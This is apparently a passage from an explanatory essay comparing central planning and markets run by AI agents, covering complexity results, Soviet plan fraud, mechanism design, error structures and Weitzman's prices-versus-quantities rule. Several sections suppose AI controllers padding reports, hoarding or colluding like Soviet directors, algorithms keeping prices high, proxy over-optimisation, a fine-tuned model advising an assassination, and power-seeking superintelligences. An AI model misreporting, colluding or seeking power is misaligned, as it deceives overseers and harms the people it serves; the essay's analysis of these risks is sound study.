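In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which might seem to answer the objection about scale. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, counts it among several major advances in the field. "Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming already had a weaker polynomial guarantee, under which the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many variables and limits the problem has.

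That answers one of the main open questions in optimisation, but it changes little for a planner. Nobody knows a furnace's electricity use to more than a few digits, so the length of the numbers never made economic plans slow to solve. Shalizi's exponent of 3.5 was also fixed, so an algorithm with a polynomial guarantee can still take a thousand years. The new algorithm also needs the same data and objective as the old ones.

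OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in the same release, but this doesn't threaten planning software. The conjecture concerned the simplex method, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional shape. OpenAI's proof shows that on some shapes even the shortest path is extremely long. Huiberts says the smallest of these shapes has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and adds that real simplex programs use tricks that the textbook version leaves out.

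### Choices that come only in whole units

Linear programming can produce a plan that calls for two-thirds of a batch of steel, but many real decisions can't be divided this way. A furnace is on or off, a power station costs money to start, and half a railway bridge is useless. Mathematicians call such problems *non-convex*, meaning that two plans may each be feasible while the plan halfway between them is not. Economies of scale also make a problem non-convex, since one large plant may do better than two plants of half the size.

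Software benchmarks support Shalizi's remaining objection, that non-convex problems can be far harder than linear ones. *MIP Benchmark* (2026), from the open-source mathematics library ojAlgo, tested programs on 148 problems that contain whole-number choices, each with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 limits. In preliminary runs, which included some commercial programs, no program could handle all 148, and each handled some that others could not. According to the benchmark, a tiny problem of this kind can be harder than a very large one. Most of the problems came from a public library that also contains some no program has ever solved.

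AI has recently made theoretical progress here too. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Subset Sum asks which numbers on a list add up to a given total, much as an operator might ask which power stations together produce exactly 1,150 megawatts. Another OpenAI result, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lowered the time for Subset Sum on a list of *n* numbers from about 2 to the power 0.5*n* to 2 to the power 0.49*n*, which halves the work for a hundred power stations.

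These results are about the hardest cases, which a planner may seldom meet. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that few real-world problems still need a general fast method. He also predicts that the October algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for logic problems. Planning software can often prove that its current plan is within, say, one per cent of the best, and that is good enough for deciding which furnace to idle. So non-convexity means that a planner can't be guaranteed to always find the best plan, but it may still find good ones.

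Non-convexity can also prevent any price, including a market price, from matching supply to demand. Suppose that the region is 50 megawatts short and one idle power station can run either at 100 megawatts or not at all, at a cost of 6,000 euros an hour. If the price is below 60 euros per megawatt-hour, the owner keeps the station off, and if it is above 60, she offers 100 megawatts, so no price makes her supply just the 50 that are needed. Shalizi acknowledged that non-convexity undermines the theorems in favour of markets as well as the case for planning.

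### Whether markets find their own prices

Hayek and Robbins thought no planner could solve the equations that market prices are supposed to satisfy. The usual explanation of how a market solves them is the rule Lange gave his planning board, under which prices rise in a shortage and fall in a surplus.

In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf published examples in which this rule never reaches a balance. One example has three households. Anna owns one unit of power, Ben one unit of heat and Carla one unit of computing. Anna wants equal amounts of power and heat, Ben wants equal amounts of heat and computing, and Carla wants equal amounts of computing and power. If all three prices are equal, each household sells half of what it has, and supply equals demand for every good.

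Now power starts at a price of 2 and the other two goods at 1. Anna sells her power for 2 and can afford two-thirds of a unit each of power and heat. Ben can afford half a unit each of heat and computing. Carla can afford one-third of a unit each of computing and power. Total demand for power is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which equals the supply, so its price does not move even though it is too high. Demand for heat is 7/6 and demand for computing is 5/6, so heat becomes more expensive and computing cheaper. In time heat is priced at 2, then computing, then power again. If each price moves in proportion to the shortage or surplus, the product of the three prices stays at 2. The balanced prices that this market could otherwise have reached have a product of about 2.8, so the prices circle them indefinitely without reaching them.

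Scarf's households are unusual because they refuse to substitute one good for another. If a rise in one price always pushes buyers towards the other goods, price adjustment does settle, and computers can quickly find the prices that balance supply and demand. Someone running a dishwasher can easily use power at ten o'clock instead of nine, but a steelworks that needs both power and technicians' time can't replace one with the other.

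In markets generally, the difficulty is not limited to one method of adjusting prices. In the 2000s Xi Chen, Bruno Codenotti and other computer scientists showed that finding balancing prices can be as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, even when the buyers want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's do. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it, and most experts doubt that such a method exists.

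The discoveries of 2026 have not provided a way round this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Theorems of this type generally show that even approximate solutions are hard to find, so this one is more likely to confirm the difficulty than to remove it. Kalai also lists a fast new algorithm for certain games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but trade is different because both sides can gain.

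A price that is hard to compute is also hard for a market to find. If trading reliably reached the balancing prices within a day, a programmer could find those prices by simulating the traders. The computer scientist Kamal Jain is known for remarking that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. A market has many computers working at once, but this helps little when the work grows quickly with the number of goods. If each additional good doubled the work, half a million household agents sharing it perfectly could handle only about nineteen more goods than one agent could in the same time.

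In real markets, people trade before prices balance supply and demand. Robert Axtell starts from this observation in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005). In his model, small groups of agents meet and swap goods whenever all of them gain, at whatever price they agree on. Trading always reaches a point where no further swap would benefit everyone involved, and the number of meetings this takes grows only moderately with the number of agents and goods.

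This is a better defence of markets than the textbook theory of balancing prices, but it guarantees less. The same good changes hands at different prices, and the final allocation depends on who met whom first. Trading also shifts wealth. A household whose agent sells its power early and cheaply ends up poorer than an identical neighbour, and later trades may not make up the loss. AI agents could trade much faster than people, but speed alone would not remove the luck. Axtell's agents also trade goods they already own, but a steelworks has to commit to a furnace before it knows what it will pay for power, and it can't undo a bad guess by swapping.

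### A planner and two markets in one simulation

Neither a planner nor a market can count on finding the ideal answer, so the useful comparison is between planners and markets that both use imperfect methods. Fernández Salguero attempted one in June 2026 with simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner works from demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculates total outputs with Leontief's equation, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust output to their expected margins over ten rounds while prices respond to shortages. An augmented version of the market has smoother prices and a larger reserve supply. A separate program gives each result a loss score, where lower is better. The score covers eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and is averaged over 25 ways of weighting them.

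| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 held-out worlds | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 100 further worlds, with stronger disruptions | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The planner beat the augmented market in all of these worlds, whatever the weighting. A search for disruptions that would reverse this result found none, though it ran for only eighteen steps in each of five kinds of world. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market and 67 per cent for the augmented market.

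Fernández Salguero does not present this as evidence that planning works better, and lists the design choices that favour the planner. The planner uses the table of inputs, while the firms neither see it nor buy inputs from each other. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets a firm enter an empty one, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. The planner's score for rights violations is fixed at zero. Its rule for essential goods targets what the scoring program measures, and the markets have no such rule. The held-out worlds are mostly new draws from the same kinds of world as the training ones. Several of the benchmark's checks on its own fairness are simply set to "true".

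The empty sectors alone could explain much of the gap in unmet demand, including the 78 per cent in the fuel crisis. They have little to do with how markets compute, because in a real economy a sector with desperate customers and no supplier would attract one, though slowly.

Another flaw on the list inflates the planner's own results. The scoring program compares a sector's total output with household demand and ignores the part that other industries use up. The benchmark normally sets each sector's capacity at 1.08 to 1.45 times household demand. In the two-industry economy of electricity and steel, that could mean a capacity of 12 units each. At full capacity, the two industries would use up 6 units of each good and deliver 6 to households that want 10. The scoring program would compare 12 with 10 and record no shortage. The benchmark also overstates the market's results, because the market's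 firms produce without any inputs. Fernández Salguero proposes applying one physical rule to both sides, under which only goods left over after production count as delivered. Either side would then get credit for 6 units.

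## Incentives: honest reports, targets and the goals of AI agents

Small errors in a planner's figures, like those in Fernández Salguero's simulation, do little damage if the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out when the people supplying the figures gain from errors in one direction. If the region's planner allocates electricity according to how much each plant's manager asks for, every manager has a reason to ask for too much.

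### Why managers under a plan misreport

Soviet factory directors had a lot to lose by reporting honestly. Harrison (2010) explains in *Forging Success* that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Many directors therefore added fictional goods to their reports, a practice known as *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Industrial customers would notice the missing goods, so directors usually needed their help with the fraud. Local party officials, whose own reputations depended on the same figures, often went along with it.

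Harsh punishment did not end the practice. Between October 1946 and January 1947, the authorities prosecuted 249 people for it and convicted 242. Yet a much larger fraud followed in Riazan province after 1958, when Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption within a few years. Officials there had huge numbers of livestock slaughtered, counted the same meat several times as it circulated between provinces, and recorded future deliveries as if they had already arrived. The scheme collapsed publicly in January 1961.

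Emigrants from the Soviet Union described small falsifications as routine and large ones as rare. A planner could correct for exaggeration if it were constant. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove suggested that it roughly was, which would leave growth figures usable. Other scholars suspected that managers cheated more when targets were tighter, which would make the planner's figures least reliable when targets were tightest.

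Soviet firms also asked for more supplies than they needed and understated their stocks, according to an account quoted by the Marxist writer Tony Cliff. The supply offices could not tell which requests were honest, so they cut orders by a set percentage, and firms asked for even more the next time. If the cut is 20 per cent, a manager who needs 100 tonnes has to ask for 125, and one who honestly asks for 100 gets 80. Hoarding was also a sensible precaution against changes of plan. Officials changed the production plan of one plant in Baku 15 times in 1954 and rarely adjusted supply plans to match.

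In 1970 a Soviet building brigade led by Zlobin began paying for materials out of a fixed contract sum and keeping half of what it saved. When suppliers sent too much, the brigade refused the surplus, which other brigades would have stockpiled. But the reward for working faster was small. The first building took 155 days and the second 82, while average daily pay rose only from 11.29 to 11.85 roubles. Brigades using this system also depended on deliveries they could not control. In Lvov, 10 of the 18 brigades that adopted it gave it up because supplies failed to arrive.

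### The ratchet effect

Planners often base next year's target on this year's output. Managers then produce less than they could, because a good result now means a harder target later. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980.

Suppose that the manager of the steelworks earns 100 euros for every tonne above her target and loses 100 for every tonne below it. Each year the planner moves the target halfway towards her latest output. If she makes one extra tonne this year, she earns 100 euros. Her target then rises by half a tonne next year, and it is still a quarter of a tonne higher the year after, and so on. If her later output stays the same, the bonuses she loses add up to 100 euros, which is exactly what she gained. She comes out ahead only because she cares less about later money. If she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the extra tonne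 is worth about 17 euros to her. In general, a bonus of *b* shrinks to

*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ),

where *r* is her discount rate and λ is the fraction of the gap between target and output that the planner closes each year. A planner that learns faster makes this worse. If an AI planner moved the target all the way to her latest output every year, λ would be 1 and the extra tonne would be worth only 9 euros.

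In August 1967 the Shchekino Chemical Combine, a fertiliser maker south of Moscow, began an experiment meant to prevent this. Planners promised to leave its wage budget unchanged for three years, so if the plant managed with fewer workers, those who stayed could share the savings. Within four years it had shed 1,039 of its 6,800 workers. Labour productivity had risen by 226 per cent, according to the plant's director, who had an interest in reporting a large gain.

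Officials then broke these promises. Between 1970 and 1975 the ministry "corrected" the wage budget seventeen times, and officials raised the plant's output targets as often as those of plants outside the experiment. By 1974 productivity had grown by another 34 per cent, but average wages had risen by only 7 per cent instead of the planned 23. Skilled workers left for easier jobs nearby, and in 1976 the plant missed its plan. Late construction and faulty new equipment contributed to this, along with the ratchet. The economist Abel Aganbegyan said that the experiment had spread slowly because of the principle that "initiative is punishable".

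The Shchekino method eventually reached thousands of enterprises, in many variants. The government issued new regulations in 1977 to speed this up. Arnot, in *The Shchekino Experiment and the Logic of Soviet Planning*, infers that the government saw the failures as purely administrative. But better-drafted rules do little for a manager who expects the ministry to change them once she has shown what her plant can do.

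### Rescues and targets met on paper

Planners also found it hard to keep promises not to cover firms' losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a firm as having a *soft budget constraint* if it expects a rescue when it spends more than it earns. In the mid-1920s, the state trusts that ran Soviet industry were already moving money from profitable enterprises to loss-making ones. Later attempts to enforce budgets by law did not last.

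Soviet weapons research shows how a budget becomes soft even when nobody wants it to. The authorities paid for long projects in instalments. Suppose a project will cost 100 million roubles and be worth 80 million. Nobody who knew this would approve it. But once the authorities have spent 60 million, they can get something worth 80 million for another 40 million, so it makes sense to continue. A designer who foresees this will start with a low estimate. The authorities defended themselves by cutting funds at unpredictable moments and replacing managers.

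*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this constraint with other commitment problems, in which someone would gain from making a promise but would later do better to break it. The paper also applies the idea to market economies. If one company's agents handled all of a hospital's purchases, a government would struggle to let that company fail, and the company would know that.

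A manager can also hit her target without doing what the planner wanted. Soviet factories made many different products, so planners set targets in roubles and added the products together at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". New products had no 1926/27 price, and *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) shows that factories got inflated prices for them into the plan, which raised their output on paper. The government abolished the system in 1950 but soon brought it back with a later base year, because it still needed a way to add up unlike goods. Targets in roubles could also reward poor work. In 1934, officials reprimanded the managers of an aircraft factory for poor quality and, days later, rewarded them for fulfilling the plan in roubles.

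### Rules that make honesty pay

*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information produce a good result while acting in their own interest. According to its best-known theorem, the *revelation principle*, for any scheme in which people misreport what they know, there is another that produces the same results and in which nobody can gain by misreporting.

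To prove this, suppose the steelworks' manager does best by asking for 125 tonnes when she needs 100. The planner can have a program exaggerate for her. She enters 100, the program submits 125 under the old rules, and she gets her 100 tonnes. She gains nothing by lying to the program, because it would then submit a different number, which she could have submitted herself and had already rejected.

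A designer can therefore consider only honest schemes without missing a better one, though there may not be a good one. The theorem also assumes that the planner keeps to the rules after hearing the truth, which the ministry responsible for Shchekino did not do.

Auctions are the standard example. Suppose the region's data centres have two blocks of computing time left tonight, and three bidders want one block each. A block is worth €10,000 to the drug company, €7,000 to the weather service and €4,000 to the film studio. The two highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the drug company and the weather service win and pay €4,000 each.

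If the studio bid 8, it would win a block alongside the drug company, but the highest losing bid would then be the weather service's 7, so the studio would pay 7 for something worth 4 to it. The weather service can't gain by bidding low either. If it bid 5, it would still win and pay 4, and if it bid 3, it would lose a block worth 7 to it that it could have bought for 4. A winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so nobody has a reason to lie.

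The rule needs changing if a bidder wants more than one block. Suppose the drug company would also pay 5 for a second block. Its own second bid is then the highest losing bid, and it can cut the price from 5 to 4 by hiding that it wants more. William Vickrey, who analysed such auctions in 1961, proposed charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Without the drug company, the studio would have had a block worth 4 to it, so the drug company pays 4 whether or not it reveals that it wants a second block.

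Collusion breaks the scheme. In the original auction, the weather service could pay the studio 2 to bid nothing. The highest losing bid would fall to zero, and both winners would get their blocks free. The blocks would still go to the right users, but the seller would lose 8 in revenue. A third block would also appear to be worth nothing when it was worth 4, so a planner that used the bids to decide whether to build another data centre would build too little. AI agents might arrange such deals more easily than people, since pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices high without an agreement.

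A soft budget can ruin the auction even without a conspiracy. If a ministry covers the studio's losses, the studio can bid 8, win, and pass the loss of 3 on to the public.

### AI subordinates without private interests

A planner could try to avoid these problems by having AI controllers run the furnaces and data centres. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle give AI agents goals that leave them no reason to shirk, so nobody would need to monitor or reward them. A controller with no bonus or leisure to protect would report its furnace's true capacity even if doing so raised next year's target, so the ratchet would do no harm.

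This works only if the controller's goal is the success of the whole plan. If its developers reward it for the output of its own furnace, it has the same reason as a Soviet factory director to order too much coke and hide its stocks. The way a planner divides up the work can create conflicts of interest, even among agents with no interests outside that work.

Mises's main argument would also apply to obedient controllers. As Megger (2025) points out in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, Mises thought that planning would fail even if everyone gave up self-interest and worked wholly for the community. Megger also argues, much as Ammous does, that planners and managers do not risk their own assets. This is less convincing for AI controllers than for people, since a controller that already cares about the plan needs no stake in it to be careful. But when people risk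 their own assets, those who keep investing badly also lose capital, however good their intentions.

Martinelli sees a different weakness in obedient subordinates. He argues that AI can find ways to reach a given goal but, unlike entrepreneurs, can't generate new goals. Even a perfectly honest controller might then never suggest a product that nobody had asked for. The distinction between pursuing goals and generating them is harder to maintain for an agent told simply to make a million dollars, an example Hadfield and Koh discuss. A person sets its final goal, but the agent has to choose the venture itself.

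Many of the planner's facts come from people who do not work for it, which is a more serious limit. If the planner gives priority on cold evenings to homes with medical equipment, some households will claim to have equipment that they don't have, and an honest AI controller will pass on the false claims. The planner could send inspectors or pay people to reveal the truth, but it would still have to design incentives for self-interested people.

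The planner's own objective is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose a crew divides a ten-hour day between production and maintenance, and the value of its work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The planner's objective counts only production hours. If the crew moves from two production hours to five, its score improves and the value of its work rises from 16 to 25. If it moves on to ten, it gets the highest possible score, but the value falls to zero. Raising the score helps at first and then does harm, so a more capable and diligent optimiser can do worse than a lazy one. Riazan's officials did something similar when they slaughtered the herds they would need in later years. Soviet managers who kept hidden reserves wasted resources, but they also left some slack between the plan and the breaking point, which fully obedient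 AI controllers would remove.

Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. People get by with incomplete contracts because they share norms that fill the gaps. A night watchman's contract may not mention the fire extinguishers, but he knows that he shouldn't sell them. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build AI agents with the same ability. To show how unpredictable training can be, they cite a language model that researchers trained to write code with security flaws. The model then also advised a user who was having trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin.

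A planner can't assume that its AI subordinates have no interests of their own. If training rewards a controller for the output it reports, it may learn to pad its reports. In the Soviet Union, this kind of fraud needed a cooperative customer, and a second controller running on the same model might cooperate in the same way.

### Incentives in a market of agents

A household that uses an agent has the planner's problem on a smaller scale, since its agent also works towards a proxy for what the household wants. The household sees its own bills and feels when its rooms are cold, and it can switch to another agent, but switching helps only if it can tell a good agent from a bad one.

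Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some are "mutants" that multiply faster than ordinary machines, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish the two kinds. The mutants take over, the whole economy ends up making machines that make machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is an extreme case, and its result depends on buyers being unable to reliably tell the machines apart. Imperfect agents can also benefit consumers. In a model by Dai and Koh, agents' systematic mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to lower their prices, which can leave consumers better off even after subtracting their losses from the mistakes.

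Principals may also choose harmful goals for their agents. If a trade would bring two firms a joint gain of 10, a firm whose agent refuses to accept less than 6 does well against an agent that will settle for 4. But if both agents insist on at least 6, they can't agree, and the firms lose the whole gain. People have long hired hard bargainers to get better terms, but Hadfield and Koh observe that principals can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's, and they warn of a race to the bottom.

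Even an agent that serves its principal perfectly can harm other people. On a windless evening, a data centre's agent might find that running diesel generators saves 300 euros compared with buying from the grid, while the smoke does 500 euros' worth of damage to the neighbours' health. The owner gains 300 euros, but the region as a whole loses 200. Aligning agents more closely with their principals would only make this happen more consistently. A central planner could count the smoke damage in its objective if its operators chose to, whereas in a market someone has to make the owner pay for it.

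Hadfield and Koh explain why the law may struggle to do that. Few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions. One solution is to register every agent to a person or firm that is liable for everything it does. Another is to let people sue the agent itself, but that deters harm only if the agent holds assets a court can seize. Trading partners could also shun agents with a bad record, as long as the agents can't falsify it. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Harry Pei in which traders can tamper with their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders and only sometimes survives among those with moderate lifespans.

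## How mistakes pass through one decision-maker or many

An agent with a spotless record can still make mistakes. When deciding whether a new project should go ahead, it may reject a good one or approve a dangerous one. How often each kind of mistake gets through depends on how careful the evaluators are, how many there are, and whether they all have to agree.

### Two kinds of mistake

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a *polyarchy* any evaluator can approve it alone.

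Suppose each evaluator approves a good project with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If two evaluators must both approve a project, a good one passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If approval from either is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and a dangerous one with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

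| Who has to approve | Good projects passed | Dangerous projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Letting either evaluator approve a project, instead of requiring both, passes 18 more of every hundred good projects and 18 more of every hundred dangerous ones. If the two kinds are equally common, this is worth doing only when a good project does more good than a dangerous one does harm. That may well be true of new phones, since a phone nobody wants mostly just loses its investors money, but it is less likely to be true of new ways to control a power grid. If a dangerous project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the polyarchy is better only when good projects outnumber dangerous ones by more than ten to one.

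A market of agents works much like a polyarchy, in that a product needs only one backer. This helps with discovering the next iPhone, but it also lets dangerous products through. A central planner can be a hierarchy that requires several approvals, but it can also rely on a single evaluator or a committee. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best size for a committee and how much agreement to require, given the cost of each extra evaluation. In the example, a committee of three that decides by majority makes fewer of both kinds of mistake than a single evaluator. A market can have such a committee only if someone has the power to stop the products it rejects.

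Requiring more approvals soon blocks most good projects. If ten evaluators must all agree, only 35 per cent of good projects pass. If any one of the ten can approve a project alone, 65 per cent of dangerous projects pass.

All of these figures depend on the evaluators' mistakes being unrelated. If a planner asks two copies of one model and they always err together, the second approval adds no protection. The *correlation* between two evaluators' mistakes, written ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With ρ = 0.5, requiring both approvals lets through 5.5 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 1 per cent.

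Centralisation also makes outcomes depend more on the quality of the people in charge. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz examined what happens over time when fewer people can appoint managers. They found that the quality of managers varies more in a more centralised system, because each decision-maker, good or bad, affects more appointments. An AI planner that helped to select or train its own successor could pass on its strengths and faults in the same way.

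### When any one agent can act

A polyarchy becomes more likely to let something dangerous through as it grows. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of wrongly taking a harmful step, the probability that at least one of them does so is

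1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of taking a mistaken step, the chance that at least one takes it is 63 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, each agent's chance would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. With half a million household agents, even a one-in-a-million chance for each gives a 39 per cent chance that at least one takes the step.

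This can happen even if no agent is selfish or reckless. In the model, each agent wants what is best for everyone, estimates the value of the step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to improve, but the outcome here depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth.

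Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly expected the rabbits to do "little harm", but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse applies only to steps that one agent can take alone. A household's agent can't black out the region by charging one car at the wrong time. But it might be able to publish a method for breaking into the grid's control systems, and the risk of that is much greater when half a million other agents could do the same. If a single planner is 1 per cent likely to make this mistake, the total risk is 1 per cent, although the planner can also make larger mistakes than any household's agent.

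A market may build too much if many agents can each start a project, but giving many owners a veto may have the opposite effect. If a new power line needs the consent of 100 landowners, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, a worthwhile line will be blocked 63 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

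Agents who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how strong the evidence should be when the true values of possible steps vary as much as the errors in estimating them. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. They doubted that people could usually do the necessary calculations. AI agents might do better, but they would need some idea of how many others faced the same choice. They would also have to care about the common good, whereas agents in a market work for their principals.

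Putting one agent in charge, even an arbitrarily chosen one, also lifts the unilateralist's curse. In a simulated group of five, letting only the tallest member decide did nearly as well as the more sophisticated method of adjusting everyone's threshold. This argument for a central planner doesn't require the planner to be clever. But if the tallest member is biased, nobody corrects the bias. A majority vote did better, coming close to what a perfectly informed group would achieve, because one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome.

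Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their admission that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own objection by saying that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. History also can't include a mistake that wiped everyone out, so it is a poor guide to steps that might do so.

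The risk from many agents depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If 100 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is 63 per cent. If the agents are identical copies that all make the same choice, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but all 100 then act at once. The average number of agents that act is one in both cases. The copies are much safer if a single act does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a dangerous secret. They can be much more dangerous if the damage grows faster than the number of agents acting, as when electric cars charging at the same time overload a power line.

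### Governing by price or by quantity

How quickly harm grows also matters when an authority has to govern agents whose costs it doesn't know. Suppose the region needs its data centres to cut their electricity use on a calm evening. The authority can pay a price for each megawatt saved and let the owners decide how much to save, or it can order a fixed cut. If it knew exactly what saving power would cost the owners, both methods would give the same result. Martin Weitzman, who later modelled the ratchet effect, worked out which does better when the authority has to guess. The rule that Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974 is

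Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

- Δ is the average advantage of setting a price over ordering a quantity, measured in money. A positive value favours the price.
- σ² is the variance of the authority's error about marginal cost, the cost of providing one more unit.
- C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the quantity increases.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes as the quantity increases. It is negative, because each additional unit is worth less than the last. A large negative value means that falling short quickly becomes very harmful.

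Suppose C″ = 2 and the authority's guess about marginal cost is always 2 too low or 2 too high, so σ² = 4. If saving each unit of power costs 2 more than expected, owners who face a price save one unit less than planned, because that brings their marginal cost back down to the price. They avoid a unit whose cost averages 1 above the price, but the region loses that unit's benefit, which averages half the size of B″ above the price. The price therefore does better than the fixed order by 1 minus half the size of B″. The result is the same if saving power costs 2 less than expected and owners save one unit more.

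With B″ = −1, the advantage of the price is +0.5, so the authority should use a price. With B″ = −5, the advantage is −1.5, so it should order a quantity. In general, a fixed quantity is better when the benefit of one more unit falls faster than the cost of one more unit rises. A price will do if a slightly smaller saving means that some screens go dim, but a central limit is safer if it means that the main line fails and the hospital loses power.

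One of Weitzman's examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would be efficient in that it would attract the cheapest operators, but too few might come forward. Similarly, when a factory runs short of a specialised ball bearing, workers and machines stand idle along the production line, so the loss can far exceed the value of the missing bearings. Weitzman therefore thought that prices set by a planning board, such as Lange's, would be a poor way to control short-run industrial production in a closed planned economy, though he did not extend this to farming.

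An authority that is unsure about the slopes has another reason to be cautious about prices. With σ² = 4 and B″ = −1, the advantage of a price, Δ, is at most 0.5, whatever C″ is. But if C″ is 0.5 rather than 2, a small misjudgement of cost changes the quantity a lot, and Δ falls to −4. Weitzman concluded that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities can.

This model's rule shows when a limit on quantity is worth imposing, either by a planner on its own factories or by a regulator on a market. It doesn't show whether planners do better than markets, because a central authority sets the price in the model. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the model to several governments that affect one another's pollution. If their uncertainties are independent, each government can still use the original rule to choose its best instrument.

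The rule also assumes that the authority cannot change its decision for a while. Weitzman noted that the choice between setting prices and setting quantities would not matter if planners could revise their instructions continuously and producers responded at once. AI systems with live data could come closer to this, which would make many mistakes less harmful. They would still need a fixed limit for a power line that can fail before anyone can change the price.

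Having many producers strengthens the case for prices, because some will have higher costs than expected and others lower, so the errors in total quantity partly cancel. With *n* similar producers and the industry's overall cost curve unchanged, Weitzman's mathematics amounts to dividing B″ by

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the correlation between the producers' marginal costs. If 1,000 producers have independent costs, the divisor is 1,000. In the example with B″ = −5, that changes Δ from −1.5 to almost +1. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is only about 2 and Δ is −0.25, so a fixed limit is still better. Adding another million producers would make almost no difference, because the divisor can never exceed 1/ρ.

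### One ruler or many possible allies

The same divisor applies to a well-known argument for having many powerful AI systems instead of one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a future with superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, that seek power for their own ends. Suppose one in ten is aligned with humanity. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler. If 1,000 survive, about 100 will be allies. They think humanity is more likely to survive with 100 powerful allies than with a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler.

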